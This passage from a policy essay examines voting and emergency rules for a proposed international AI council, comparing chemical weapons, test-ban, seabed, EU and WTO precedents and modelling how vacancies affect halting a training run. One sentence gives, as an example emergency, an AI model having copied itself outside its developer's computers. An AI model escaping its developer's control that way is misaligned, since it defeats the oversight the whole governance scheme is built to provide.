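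A milder version lets a large majority reject the proposal. Any party to the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a surprise visit, or *challenge inspection*, to a site in another member country. Under the convention's *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, the inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the Executive Council (31 of its 41 members) vote against it within 12 hours because the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. If the council later finds that the request was an abuse, it can consider making the accuser pay.

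A chemical weapons inspection goes ahead if nobody votes, but an inspection under the treaty banning nuclear tests, which is not yet in force, needs 30 votes from an Executive Council of 51. The council has 96 hours to decide, according to Chalmers and Wingo (2024), who describe these rules in *Enforcing the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*. Twenty-two members can therefore prevent an inspection by abstaining. Chalmers and Wingo cite a warning from the US National Academy of Sciences that the council may demand so much evidence that it never orders an inspection.

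The chemical rule looks much stronger, but no government had requested a challenge inspection by July 2025, 28 years after the convention took effect, according to the *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) from the OPCW, which enforces the convention. After a chlorine attack in the Syrian town of Douma in April 2018, the United States, France and Britain instead fired more than 100 missiles at suspected weapons sites. Greengarden (2020), in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, argues that they should have requested an inspection first, but concedes that it might have found little. Syria had already delayed a different kind of inspection at one of the bombed sites until more than five weeks after inspectors gave notice.

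A voting rule can't get inspectors into a country. The OPCW also found that 51 member states had not said where inspectors may enter, and that 20 had given no usable information about visas. An AI council would need entry points and visas arranged for data centre inspectors before it needed a rule about silence.

Reverse voting also shifts political pressure onto whoever makes the proposal. Under a 2011 EU rule, if the European Commission recommends fining a eurozone government for breaking the deficit rules, the fine takes effect unless a large majority of finance ministers rejects it within ten days. In 2016 the Commission recommended that Spain and Portugal pay nothing. Lawyers also questioned whether EU legislation could reverse a voting rule in this way without a treaty change, a question that *The Reverse Majority Voting under the ‘Six Pack’* examines. The drafters of an AI treaty could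 avoid that dispute by including reverse voting in the original text.

The seabed regime's rules favour the applicant when the Authority's council does not act. In 1997 the council considered its first exploration plans, which under the 1994 agreement "shall be considered to be approved" if they met certain conditions. The council recessed for nearly an hour so that members could look through the folders (United Nations, 1997). Some developing countries complained that they were deciding without all the information they needed, but the council acted that day. The Pew Charitable Trusts (2023) discussed ways to avoid leaving the council unable to prevent the approval of a mining plan.

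Silence from an AI council's members should count as approval more readily for inspections than for training runs. An unnecessary inspection takes up a company's time and may expose some of its secrets, but a licence granted wrongly could do much more harm. Full reverse consensus, in which a proposal stands unless every member rejects it, would still go too far, because one hostile member could keep any halt in force. If ten of 15 members could overturn a halt proposed by the secretariat, the staff would gain a lot of power, but no single government could impose its wishes on the rest.

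### Letting the staff act first

Emergency powers let the technical staff act before the council meets. Under the draft superintelligence agreement by Scher and colleagues, the director-general can tighten limits for 30 days, and the technical body can halt an approved training run that shows worrying capabilities. The halt has no time limit, but the United States or China could veto it at once. The staff can therefore act quickly against anyone except those two governments, whose companies matter most.

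The International Seabed Authority used a power of this kind in November 2023, after Greenpeace activists boarded the *MV Coco*, a ship working for a subsidiary of The Metals Company. The authority's rules let its secretary-general take measures lasting up to 90 days when an incident threatens serious harm to the marine environment. According to the authority's *Notification of immediate measures of a temporary nature* (2023), which the council received two days after the boarding began, the secretary-general told the activists to stop interfering with the ship. He also told Greenpeace and the company to report every day and to arrange for the activists to leave safely.

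The secretary-general acted quickly, and boarding a working ship at sea can endanger people. But he decided for himself what counted as an emergency, and critics already considered him too close to the company. He also used a power meant for protecting the sea to act against people who were protesting for the same purpose. An AI treaty should define an emergency narrowly, for example as a model having copied itself outside its developer's computers, and should let staff pause work but not punish anyone.

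Later review can come from a court as well as from the council. After The Metals Company applied for an American permit, the seabed council asked its secretary-general in July 2025 to get information from contractors that might be breaking their contracts, according to Bloomberg Law's *Seabed Regulators to Question Mining Firms Seeking US Licenses* (2025). Two contractors took the Authority to an international tribunal over the inquiry. The Authority received their applications on 5 June 2026, and the judges issued temporary orders on 18 July, according to the International Seabed Authority's *Provisional Measures Orders prescribed by the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the ITLOS* (2026). ICAS explains that at that stage the judges considered only whether the way the Authority ran its inquiry could irreparably harm the contractors' rights before a final judgment.

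Six weeks is quick for an international court, but a 30-day pause would be over by then. An AI company would need a hearing within days, and the judges would then have as much power over the pause as the staff have.

### One training run under two rulebooks

Suppose a company plans to start a large training run in 30 days and the secretariat considers the run risky. Four of the council's 15 seats are vacant, so 11 members can vote.

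Under the first rulebook, any decision needs ten votes out of all 15 seats, and the run may start if the council decides nothing. Stopping the run therefore takes ten of the 11 members. Two members can prevent this by voting for the run or by not voting, so the company's home government needs only one ally.

Under the second rulebook, a decision needs the votes of two thirds of the filled seats, which means eight votes. If neither side has eight after 30 days, the run stays suspended for another 90. Forbidding the run outright takes eight members, but four can keep it suspended just by declining to approve it.

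| Members who want to stop the run, out of 11 | First rulebook | Second rulebook |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or 11 | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| 8 or 9 | Goes ahead | Forbidden |
| 4 to 7 | Goes ahead | Suspended for 90 days |
| 0 to 3 | Goes ahead | Goes ahead |

Under the first rulebook, vacancies are the main reason the council fails to stop the run. If each member is 80 percent likely to vote to stop it, independently of the others, a full council of 15 reaches the required ten votes 94 percent of the time. With four seats empty, that falls to 32 percent. Under the second rulebook, the 11 members reach the eight votes they need 84 percent of the time, and nearly all the other cases end in a suspension.

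The second rulebook also removes the reward for leaving a seat empty. Suppose seven members want to stop the run and four want to allow it. Neither side has the eight votes needed for two thirds, so the run is suspended. If one of the four governments recalls its member and leaves the seat vacant, only ten seats are filled, the threshold drops to seven, and the seven members can ban the run.

The first rulebook gives power to the company and its home government, while the second gives it to cautious members and to any four governments that want to slow a rival's laboratory for commercial or military reasons. If the suspension renews automatically after 90 days, four members can hold up the run indefinitely, but if it lapses, the company only has to wait. The rules could let a majority of the filled seats (six of the 11) decide at that point, with the chair breaking a tie. The council would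 then reach a decision within about 120 days, though AI time horizons would roughly double in that time at the pace METR reported.

### Would powerful states accept being bound while absent?

A government with a large AI industry may refuse to join a council that can stop its companies' research while its seat is empty. The United States has more reason to worry about this than most countries, because the Senate is slow to confirm appointees and most of the leading laboratories are American.

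In January 1950 the Soviet Union began to boycott the UN Security Council over who should represent China. While it was away, the Council called on governments to help defend South Korea. The Soviet Union returned in August, having learned that the Council could act without it. But it called the decisions made in its absence illegal and did not obey them. An absent United States could respond to an AI council in the same way, and the council could not make it comply.

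One reply is that the other rules make absence largely a choice, because a state can keep its old member in office, send an alternate or appoint a temporary delegate. The president may be willing to fill the seat when the Senate is not, but international law treats them as one state, which cannot use its domestic law to excuse breaking a treaty. This argument would persuade foreign diplomats more than senators.

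Reciprocity is a better argument, because if an empty American seat could stop the council, so could an empty Chinese one, and Washington would not want to give Beijing that power. Similar reasoning helped persuade the United States to accept reverse consensus at the WTO, which meant that other governments could no longer block rulings it had won. When it later became frustrated with rulings against it, it blocked the appointment of judges, which still required ordinary consensus. An AI treaty would have to prevent a single government from blocking appointments as well as votes.

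The treaty could also limit what the council may do to an absent member. The council could suspend a run for 90 days, but before forbidding it permanently, it would have to give the absent government another 30 days to send somebody. Some governments might even find absence convenient, because a president could then tell an angry AI company that the government had not approved the decision. IP Quarterly's *Brussels Briefing* mentions "strategic coffee breaks" among the ways EU leaders got round the Hungarian prime minister Viktor Orbán's refusal to support decisions on Ukraine. In December 2023 he left the room while the others agreed to open membership talks, and could then say that he had not approved them.

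These replies might satisfy a country like Japan or Britain, but probably not the current US administration, which rejects the council's authority even when an American is present. If this administration or a later one agreed to negotiate, the drafters would have to settle the rules on absence before anyone signed, because the states that benefit from a deadlock can usually prevent later changes. Amending the International Court of Justice's statute, for instance, requires ratification by all five permanent members of the Security Council, according to *Election of Judges to the International Court of Justice*.
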